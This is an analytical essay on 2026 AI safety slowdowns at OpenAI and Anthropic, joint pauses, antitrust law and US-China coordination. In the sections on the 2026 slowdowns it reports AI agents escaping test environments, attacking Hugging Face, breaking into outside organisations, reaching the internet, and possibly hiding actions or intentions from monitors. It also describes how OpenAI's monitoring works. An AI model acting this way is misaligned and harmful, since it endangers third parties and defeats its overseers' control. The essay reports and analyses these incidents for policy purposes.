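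This has some logic, because OpenAI's restraint prevents less harm once a careless rival has released the same capability. But one careless release could also lower everyone's standards, much as players in the online race experiment seemed to copy a rival's unsafe moves. The clause covers only releases, so a rival's careless internal model would not trigger it. The clause may be changed or dropped, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

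Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that commitment, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Google DeepMind added a broader condition to its Frontier Safety Framework in 2025, when it said that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

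| Policy | Condition about rivals | If the company leads | If the company follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | A careful rival is likely to reach AGI first | No duty | Stops competing and helps the rival |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May relax its safeguards | May relax its safeguards |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (2026) | Anthropic has a significant lead | Holds back if the danger is serious | No duty to pause |
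| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | Other developers adopt similar protocols | May not follow its own protocols if others don't | May not follow its own protocols if others don't |

The OpenAI and Anthropic clauses would work well together if Anthropic were far ahead. Anthropic would hold back, and OpenAI would help if it thought Anthropic was careful enough. If OpenAI were far ahead, its capability thresholds might slow it down, but no clause about its lead would. If the two were a few weeks apart, as they were for much of 2026, Anthropic would lack a significant lead, and OpenAI would have little reason to think Anthropic would finish first.

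### The slowdowns of 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. In early August, OpenAI concluded that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework. These events led to OpenAI's slowdowns in July and August, and probably to Anthropic's in August.

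| Date | Work that stopped, or model held back | Trigger | Length | Cost the company stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic: public release of Mythos | Its hacking ability | About 4 months | A "significant chunk" of a lead of several months |
| July | OpenAI: internal use of leading models that could run code or reach the internet | Hugging Face attack | Until each task passed a review | "Great cost and delays" to research, for the security work as a whole |
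| August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | 2 weeks | As above |
| August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | As above | Until 28 August | As above |
| August | Anthropic: its riskier training environments | Probably the summer's intrusions | Several weeks | – |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of its leading models | A research model got limited internet access | 11 days | – |
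| 28 September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | Open-ended | – |
| November to January | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | A higher safety standard, with no incident behind it | At least 6 weeks | "Very substantial" |

Withholding Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra delayed products but did not necessarily slow research. In the other entries, developers stopped some capability work, but none stopped all of it. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during OpenAI's August pause.

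OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest planned run, so that run probably contributed little to the version customers received. However, an AFP report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*, describes the run as the one that would produce Astra.

### What the companies did with the time

OpenAI used its August pause mainly to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers check the model's internal activity at every piece of text it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. Staff should get an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, they should stop the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.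 This system responds to activity within a single task, and it could stop a training run long before the company's leaders had decided whether to slow down.

The monitoring has limits. AFP notes that OpenAI's own 2025 research found that a model can learn to hide its intentions in its reasoning if it detects that it is being watched.

Monitoring also uses computing power for as long as it runs, which OpenAI estimates at 20% of the amount used by the monitored models. If those models use half of all OpenAI's computing power, monitoring adds 10% to the total, and on a fixed computing budget everything runs at about 91% of its former speed. That is like losing 33 days a year, compared with 25 days for OpenAI's August and September training pauses together. This ongoing part of the safety tax could therefore slow OpenAI more than the pauses that made the news, although a leader can sustain it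 for longer.

In September, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company admitting that agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

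These tests support the case for late timing, because weaker agents would probably have missed some of the flaws. But nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed that the defences were now good enough. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found more weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

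Anthropic's delay comes closest to a late safety push, because the company reassigned staff to safety work as well as postponing its model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical staff had already switched to alignment, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders, were following. Anthropic had also fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. These security measures make the model weights harder to steal and so protect the lead that the delay is reducing.

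Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the six-week delay on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a full pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants to slow down "at this most treacherous stretch of the journey". He had written in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, whereas this delay is about a ninth of a year.

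Anthropic also stopped using each new record-setting model for research on future models during the first 14 days after training, except for safety work. Staff can keep using the previous model, so the rule slows research only a little. If a new model made research 10% faster than its predecessor did, two weeks without it would delay progress by about a day and a half.

### How much of a lead six weeks uses up

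Amodei called the delay very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. At the usual rate of progress, the six-week delay is about a third of the five-point lead Anthropic held on Epoch's index in November, or about two thirds if progress is now twice as fast.

Anthropic would lose less time than the pause lasts because other capability work continues. Amodei added in a footnote that smaller-scale work would win back part of the lost time, though far from all of it, according to *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, a report in the Russian magazine Profile. If Anthropic recovered two weeks of a six-week pause, for example, it would give up about a month of its lead.

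Anthropic had decided on the delay by 26 October, when its stock-market prospectus became public. OpenAI still ranked first on Epoch's index then, so Anthropic was behind in released models. OpenAI had itself been behind Anthropic on the index when it stopped training in August. Anthropic's policy promises a pause only if the company has a significant lead, but neither company waited for one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

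When a follower pauses, the leader's lead grows. The pause can still reduce the danger from the follower's own systems, and Gan's model suggests that most of the benefit of acting alone comes from this reduction.

### Whether rivals slowed down

Anthropic did not publicly join OpenAI's pause in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that four days before OpenAI's announcement on 18 August, Anthropic had said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. On 31 August, however, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped its riskier training environments for several weeks. If those weeks came before the disclosure, part of its training had probably stopped while it was defending its decision not to pause.

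The summer's intrusions would explain both pauses just as well as one company following the other. Amodei wrote in September that every leading AI company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. If both companies were responding to the intrusions, their pauses are little help in predicting whether either would respond to a pause by the other.

Rivals continued to release models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause. Google disclosed on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Developers had done most of the work on these models well before releasing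 them, so the releases are weak evidence of how fast Anthropic and Google were developing new models during OpenAI's pauses.

Rivals also had little chance to respond. *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, infers that the two-week pause began at least two weeks before OpenAI announced it. OpenAI had already resumed that training when it announced the pause. Opus 5.5 came out a few days before OpenAI disclosed its September pause, and OpenAI did not reveal until 23 October that the pause had ended on 1 October. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader slows down partly in the hope that its follower will join it, which requires the follower to know about the pause.

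Announcing a pause at the start also risks encouraging rivals to work faster. In the patent race model by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, a follower is willing to speed up its research when it expects the leader to go slowly. An outside evaluator could confirm a pause to rivals without telling them how much research remained, but they would still learn that they had a chance to catch up.

OpenAI did quickly match Anthropic's September promise to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Giving such access is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than months of training. Even so, thezvi finds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators are not getting the full access they were promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

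Amodei describes how more demanding forms of restraint might also spread. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that other companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few of these conversations. This may work well for publishing risk reports or adding safeguards. But a rival that copies a six-week delay also loses six weeks, which it might consider a lot to give up for more attractive job offers.

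### Whether the order at the top changed

OpenAI paused in August while trailing Anthropic, then took first place on 3 September. It paused again later that month, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and lost first place to Anthropic on 9 November. First place had already been changing hands every few months, so neither change is good evidence that pausing is harmless or that it makes a company lose its lead.

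The pauses were also too short to explain the changes. Scores on Epoch's index rise 14 points a year, so a two-week delay sets a developer back about half a point. Astra was two points ahead of Anthropic's best model in early September, so OpenAI would probably have taken first place with or without the pause.

In November OpenAI was five points behind. Its two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, which equals about one point of progress at the usual rate, or two at double that rate. Even if every day of pausing delayed OpenAI's next model by a full day, the pauses would account for less than half of the gap. GPT-6.1 Astra might have closed some of the rest, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell without its score.

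A slowdown of one or two points would also be hard to detect afterward, because Epoch's scores are uncertain by more than that. In addition, the companies chose when to pause. OpenAI paused because its models had become unusually capable and had behaved badly, and unusually capable models also raise a company's score. A model that sets a record soon after a pause may therefore do so because of the same abilities that led the company to pause.

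Estimating the effect of a pause would require knowing how fast each company's internal models improved before, during and after it, and how fast they would have improved without it. Evaluators inside several companies could measure the actual rates. Estimating the rates without a pause would still require a comparison with similar companies that did not pause, but there are only a handful of leading developers, and they all watch one another.

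### Investors and the charge of self-interest

OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing stock-market listings when they made these decisions. New models bring in revenue, and investors buy AI shares largely because they expect that revenue to grow. Anthropic raised $81 billion on 19 November in the largest listing on record.

Anthropic had warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. It had also disclosed a delay to pretraining of "more than a month". Buyers could therefore have known about much of the delay, and Anthropic still raised the money. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV.

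That rise is weak evidence that investors welcomed the delay. The index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of the same day, which forced index funds to buy the shares. The shares had also risen 24% from a low on 25 November before the essay appeared. The successful listing is better evidence, and it suggests that investors will accept a delay of about six weeks from a company whose revenue is growing quickly.

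So far, though, the delay has probably cost Anthropic few sales. It released Fable 5.2 ten days before the listing, and a model that started pretraining in November would probably not have reached customers before 2027. Withholding a finished model gives up revenue sooner. Anthropic withheld Mythos, and it has paused general releases of new leading models until it gets better at detecting misuse. OpenAI gave up the revenue from GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions support Amodei's claim that Anthropic has sometimes given up revenue for its mission, and they show that OpenAI will sometimes do the same. thezvi is less generous to Anthropic, saying that it sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

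Critics think the companies benefit from these promises and pauses. 财联社 calls such announcements the latest American fashion for showing off a model's capabilities. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company calling for a slower race was winning it and preparing to go public. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, told followers that rules only companies with large legal teams can afford would let the incumbents shut out newcomers. In 2025, before the pauses, the White House AI adviser David Sacks had already accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Albergotti (2025) reports in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. Albergotti himself thought Anthropic's leaders were sincere.

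Tech Trenches complains more specifically that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, nobody will see the training start, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The essay still accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A company also gives up other work when it moves more than 100 people, though outsiders cannot easily check that either.

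Keeping staff may be another reason to pause. Several senior safety and ethics staff had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would leave if the company did not pause. Losing researchers also slows a company down, so a short pause can save as much time as it takes.

Sincere concern and self-interest can both lead to a six-week delay. The motive hardly matters when the delay is short, but it matters more as the pause becomes expensive. The two to nine months in Greenblatt's Plan C would cover at least one generation of models at the rate Anthropic released them in 2026, and might require a company to stop the smaller-scale work that has continued through every pause so far. Staff and investors who support six weeks might not support that. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied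 with its progress by January. By then, rivals would have had time to respond, and shareholders would be watching the cost.

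## Joint slowdowns by a few leading developers

A developer that slows down alone loses ground to its nearest competitor within weeks. If the two slow down together, neither gains on the other, and they can continue the slowdown until a developer outside the agreement catches up. How long they can slow down therefore depends on the group's lead, which is the time the most capable outsider would need to reach the level of the group's leader.

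### The group's lead

Suppose company A is in front, B is a month behind A, and C is a month behind B. An outsider is five months behind A. If A stops alone, B catches up after a month. If all three agree not to go beyond A's present level, the outsider doesn't catch up for five months. A pauses for all five, B pauses for four after taking a month to reach the limit, and C pauses for three after taking two.

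If another developer, D, is three months behind A and refuses to join, it will reach the limit after three months, so everyone else's pause will be two months shorter.

| Months of pause | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stops alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |
| A, B and C agree | 5 | 4 | 3 | – | 12 |
| D appears and refuses | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| D joins | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 14 |

Under this agreement, A gives up its lead over B and C. The members could instead freeze where they are. That would preserve their ranking, but the outsider would overtake C after three months and B after four. A would prefer the freeze, while C would have little reason to accept it.

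A pause of a given length requires the agreement of every developer that could catch up within that time. On Epoch's August figures, a four-month pause would have needed only Anthropic and OpenAI to agree, while a six-month pause would also have needed Google, xAI and two Chinese companies. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei estimates American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that he treats that lead as the most that a slowdown among democracies could use up.

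### What an agreement needs

A joint slowdown first requires a small number of members. If every company checks every other, two companies form one pair, four form six and eight form 28. A shared inspector makes this easier because it needs access to each company only once, but every extra member is still one more company that can refuse.

The members also need a limit they can measure and a way to find hidden work. The New Indian Express article *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* compares this problem with arms control. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not detect them from a distance. Later treaties capped missiles, which satellites can count, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

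Inspectors therefore have to work inside the companies. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing, and points to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. The evaluators would need to see the work and judge its purpose. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides what counts as capability research and what counts as the safety research it exempts from its own 14-day rule. A pact member with the same discretion could relabel capability research as safety research.

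Finally, the members need a way to respond to breaches. They can all resume full speed, which requires no court but ends the agreement over what may be a small violation. A regulator could instead stop the offender's training run and leave the other limits in place. Companies could write fines into a contract, but a court would not enforce a contract that broke competition law.

### Limits on training, release, internal use and capability

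An agreement can limit different stages of a model's life.

| Limit on | What it slows | Main gap | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The creation of stronger models | Better methods get more from the same computing power | Inspectors with access to data centres |
| Release | Sales, and misuse by customers | Internal models keep improving | Anyone |
| Internal use | The use of new models to build their successors | Companies can relabel research as safety work | Evaluators who can see what staff use models for |
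| Capability | Progress past an agreed threshold | Tests can miss abilities | Evaluators who can test internal models |

The release limit is the easiest to check but the least useful for a late safety push. A limit on internal use restrains research directly but requires the most intrusive inspection. A capability limit adapts to better methods and stops a company only when its models become dangerous, but it requires competitors to agree on what counts as dangerous and how to measure it.

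### Proposals from the companies and their staff

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported more than 1,200 signatures. Altman said that OpenAI had helped word the letter.

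As thezvi points out in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the letter asks for the ability to slow down later, not for a pause now. Senator Bernie Sanders did call for an immediate pause. He wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, quoting their companies' promises to stop if their models became too dangerous.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving rejects the letter's premise that a company cannot stop alone. He argues that the danger is already so great that stopping is rational whatever rivals do, and that if one company stopped, it would be easier for others to follow. If he is right, the companies are not in a prisoner's dilemma, and the first can stop without an agreement. thezvi did not yet agree, but was much less sure than two weeks earlier.

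In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposes three steps: AI companies accept embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He says a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

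Within nine hours, Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, had endorsed the essay. Berkowitz questions whether they agree on what "slow" means. Hassabis said the details needed work, and none of the endorsements Berkowitz quotes includes a limit.

In Part 2, published on 30 November, Amodei turned from agreements to law. He argues that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. His proposed law would cover only companies at or near the frontier and contain five elements:

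- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block release, training or internal use.
- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation.
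- Regulators could stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds if safety had not kept up.

Amodei prefers such thresholds to caps on computing power. According to Diario TI, he does not propose specific values and would let an expert agency set them, such as CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI.

The waiting period is the most direct limit on speed. It is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human involvement, and to give researchers time to study each new model, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains. Safety work would be exempt. How much the wait slows a company depends on how much the new model would speed up its research. A company that has to wait 90 days, using its old model in the meantime, loses about eight days of progress if the new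 model would have made research 10% faster, 45 days if twice as fast, and 81 days if ten times as fast. The rule would therefore slow companies only a little today, and most if AI began to improve itself rapidly.

It would also limit companies to four to six cycles of major self-improvement a year. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst whom thezvi quotes, expects that fully automated AI research would otherwise make several months' worth of progress, at today's pace, at least every 24 hours. A company might try to avoid the wait by splitting a large improvement into steps too small to count as "much more capable", so the rule would have to add up successive gains.

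thezvi supports most of the five elements but doubts that they have enough force. He sees no way to specify a risk report that an unwilling company could not game, and notes that Anthropic already writes one safety framework to comply with California law and another for itself.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They propose a limit on how far AI may surpass people, because even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human understanding and control. The limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They also want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

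Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that stopping superintelligence would take something like global surveillance. Altman now writes that limits are "not a natural position" for him, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

The statement suggests perplexity as the main measure of capability, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the actual next word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one half, its perplexity falls to 2. A single number like this is convenient for a treaty or law, and a company can track it during training.

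But to compare perplexity, companies would have to use the same unseen text and correct for differences in how their models split it into tokens. Perplexity may also miss what a model learns after pretraining, and Hammond attributes most of the newest capabilities to that later training. If so, a company's models could become much more dangerous without crossing the threshold.

OpenAI proposes that the first threshold should depend on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. It says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals work to similar standards. It has published its own perplexity results over time, although they are commercially sensitive. These results could help rivals judge OpenAI's progress, but OpenAI has not said at what perplexity it would stop.

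### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

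None of those measures limits how fast a company may develop AI, though an auditor might slow a company down indirectly by finding a danger that its board then acts on. The Accord would be useful for a joint slowdown mainly because it could help establish inspection. Amodei writes that the Accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

Trump opposes slowing down. He called the idea that AI might take over the world a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. As long as he holds that view, the companies are unlikely to get a federal rule requiring all of them to slow down.

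### Why an agreement to slow down may be unlawful

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to produce less is a classic violation, because scarcity raises prices just as price-fixing does. If AI companies agree to improve their models more slowly, customers get less for their subscriptions than they would under competition.

A safety motive doesn't make such an agreement lawful. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that it would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Court rejected the defence that competition was itself harmful. Companies that defended a joint slowdown on the grounds that racing is dangerous would be making a very similar argument.

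A company can legally decide on its own to slow down, even if it expects its rivals to respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes a follower that slows down after seeing the leader do so, which may therefore be possible without an unlawful agreement. But public promises to slow down if others do may be used as evidence of such an agreement.

Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a class action in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026, accusing OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google of illegally agreeing to slow development. They say the companies mostly reached this agreement on 12 September, when the other companies' leaders endorsed Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's essay, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

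ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also cite the July letter as evidence of earlier talks. They object to private coordination, but not to a company slowing down alone or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

*AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in October the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate its case from the others and invoke arbitration. By 16 November the judge had refused to separate the case, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). That ruling doesn't settle whether the companies had an agreement or whether any agreement was unlawful.

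### Whether the companies need an exemption

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but said OpenAI could begin without waiting for an exemption. Hammond favours a consortium modelled on section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The consortium would share safety methods, pay for outside evaluation and enforce a protocol for coordinated delays.

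The two federal antitrust agencies are sceptical of an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law already allows enough cooperation on safety. He has offered to meet any company with a specific concern, and his department is reportedly considering new guidance.

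Woodward points to a 2014 statement in which the two agencies said that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break the law. AI companies could probably share incident reports, model weaknesses and fixes on the same basis. But Mondaq warns that the statement may not cover an agreement on release dates, capabilities or the pace of development, which a joint slowdown requires.

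Guidance also gives companies less protection than an exemption would, which is the best argument for an exemption. Guidance describes how the agencies will use their own powers but does not bind private plaintiffs or state governments. The class action could have gone ahead even if Woodward had already issued guidance approving talks about pacing.

The main argument against an antitrust exemption is that companies could use it to protect their profits. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says that the law already allows genuine cooperation on safety and that companies can build safe products without coordinating. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Kanter's point holds for safety methods that each company can adopt by itself, but it is weaker for a slowdown that no company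 will begin unless its rivals join.

A law that limited every company directly would avoid the antitrust problem, since the companies would be obeying the government rather than making an agreement with each other. If Congress will not pass one, a narrow antitrust exemption could require government supervision, public terms and an end date, and bar any discussion of prices or customers. Those conditions would make the exemption harder to abuse, but an enforceable limit would still be needed.

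### Advantage to outsiders

A joint slowdown gives outsiders time to catch up, and the outsiders may be less careful than the group. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, made this objection to Amodei's essay. Amodei wants to slow down without losing the United States' lead in AI, so he proposes restricting China's access to chips and to foreign data centres while American companies pace themselves.

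A group can pause for longer if outsiders progress more slowly. If a chip shortage slows the outsider in the earlier example by a fifth, A's pause lasts six and a quarter months instead of five. But restrictions give the outsider no reason to stop when it catches up.

A commentary in The New Indian Express describes a two-player race model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model has four outcomes: both sides pause, both race, both want to pause but fear betrayal, or the leader pauses while the follower sprints. In the model, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to expect greater harm from a catastrophe, but a smaller chip supply does not make it stop. The commentary therefore criticises Amodei for giving three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing evidence of incidents with China. Chip controls provide more time, while evidence of danger might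 persuade the follower to join a pause.

thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if the question is whether Chinese companies would push far beyond the present frontier on their own. A group could test Second Thoughts' claim that Chinese progress depends on American models by watching how fast outsiders advance during a short pause before committing to a longer one.

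Open-weight developers pose a different problem, because once one of them reaches the group's level, anyone can use a model as strong as the group's best, perhaps without safeguards. Defenders would then no longer have better AI than attackers, and Amodei expects carefully built AI to be among the best defences against careless or malicious use. A group that wants to keep that advantage has to resume development before it loses its whole lead, or use the pause to repair vulnerable software with the models it already has.

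### Protection for incumbents

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* repeats Le Pogam's objection that expensive rules would shut out newcomers. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler's argument that regulation is usually acquired by the industry it regulates.

Amodei replies that his law would exempt smaller companies. The exemption would spare a newcomer until it approached the frontier, and by then it would have raised a great deal of money. The objection is stronger against audits and paperwork than against a limit on capability. Large companies can bear the fixed cost of audits more easily than small ones, while a capability limit holds back the companies in front and lets the others catch up. Incumbents who wanted only protection would therefore choose audits without the limit.

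Independent inspection is harder to guarantee. The American Conservative reports that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets some funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A rival would have reason to want inspectors whom Anthropic had neither chosen nor paid, although such ties do not show that an evaluator is biased.

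### Talks between the United States and China

Amodei's September essay describes four levels of increasing coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One of the higher levels is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he models on the SALT missile agreements. The New Indian Express objects that nobody has built an instrument that could measure that speed. Inspectors who might measure it inside American companies would also need access to Chinese ones.

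The governments have agreed on much less. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two sides planned their next exchange for November at the latest. The incident channel could give each government evidence of danger that it would otherwise miss, but it does not limit AI development in either country.

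Chinese state media have been hostile to pacing led by American companies. China Daily compared Amodei's proposal to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list, Tom's Hardware reports. The Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global governance, according to Alberto. That reading is easy to defend because Amodei wants to widen the American lead while asking China to cooperate. If a joint slowdown is to last longer than the American lead, China would have to stop when it catches up, and Amodei would need to offer it something in return.

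## Creating a longer lead through mergers or a single national project

A government could deliberately create a clear leader by letting the strongest developers merge or by gathering their staff and computing power in one national project. It could also slow the followers by restricting their access to chips or by making the leader's work harder to steal.

### What each measure would add to the lead

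Merging with its nearest rival can lengthen a developer's lead without speeding up its work. By Epoch's figures, Anthropic and OpenAI were 0.7 months apart in August. If they had merged then, the new company would have been 4.4 months ahead of its nearest rival, Moonshot in China. Adding Google, xAI and Meta to the merger would not have lengthened this lead, because Moonshot was ahead of all three.

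A national project could also put the computing power of several companies into one training run. At the growth rates in the earlier overhang calculation, effective computing power (more chips and better methods combined) doubles every 4.8 months. Pooling five equal shares would give the project 2.3 extra doublings, or about 11 months of progress. That is an upper limit, because the project would still need computing power for experiments and customers. Reorganising also takes time, and if it halted progress for two months, the project would lose two of its 4.4 months.

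Export controls lengthen the lead over foreign followers but not over domestic ones. If they froze Chinese developers' computing power, those developers would still progress at three fifths of their former pace through better methods alone. Moonshot would then need 7.3 months to reach the leader's current level. If the leader continued at full speed for a year before slowing down, its lead would be about 15 months. Controls therefore have to start long before the leader slows down for safety.

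| Measure | Months ahead of nearest American rival | Months ahead of nearest Chinese rival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 4.4 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI merge | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Five American developers pool their computing power | No rival left | Up to 16 |
| Three Chinese developers then do the same | No rival left | Up to 8 |
| Export controls freeze Chinese computing power | 0.7 | 7, or 15 after a year |

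Better security makes a sudden loss of the lead less likely, though it does not add to these figures. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that a leader who speeds up often speeds up its rivals too, because knowledge about AI leaks easily. It cites Anthropic, which reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its models in more than 16 million exchanges.

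The same two law professors point out that leads in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades. Those leads depend on factories and practical skills that nobody can copy over a network. Controls on chips are therefore likely to hold a rival back for longer than secrecy about methods would.

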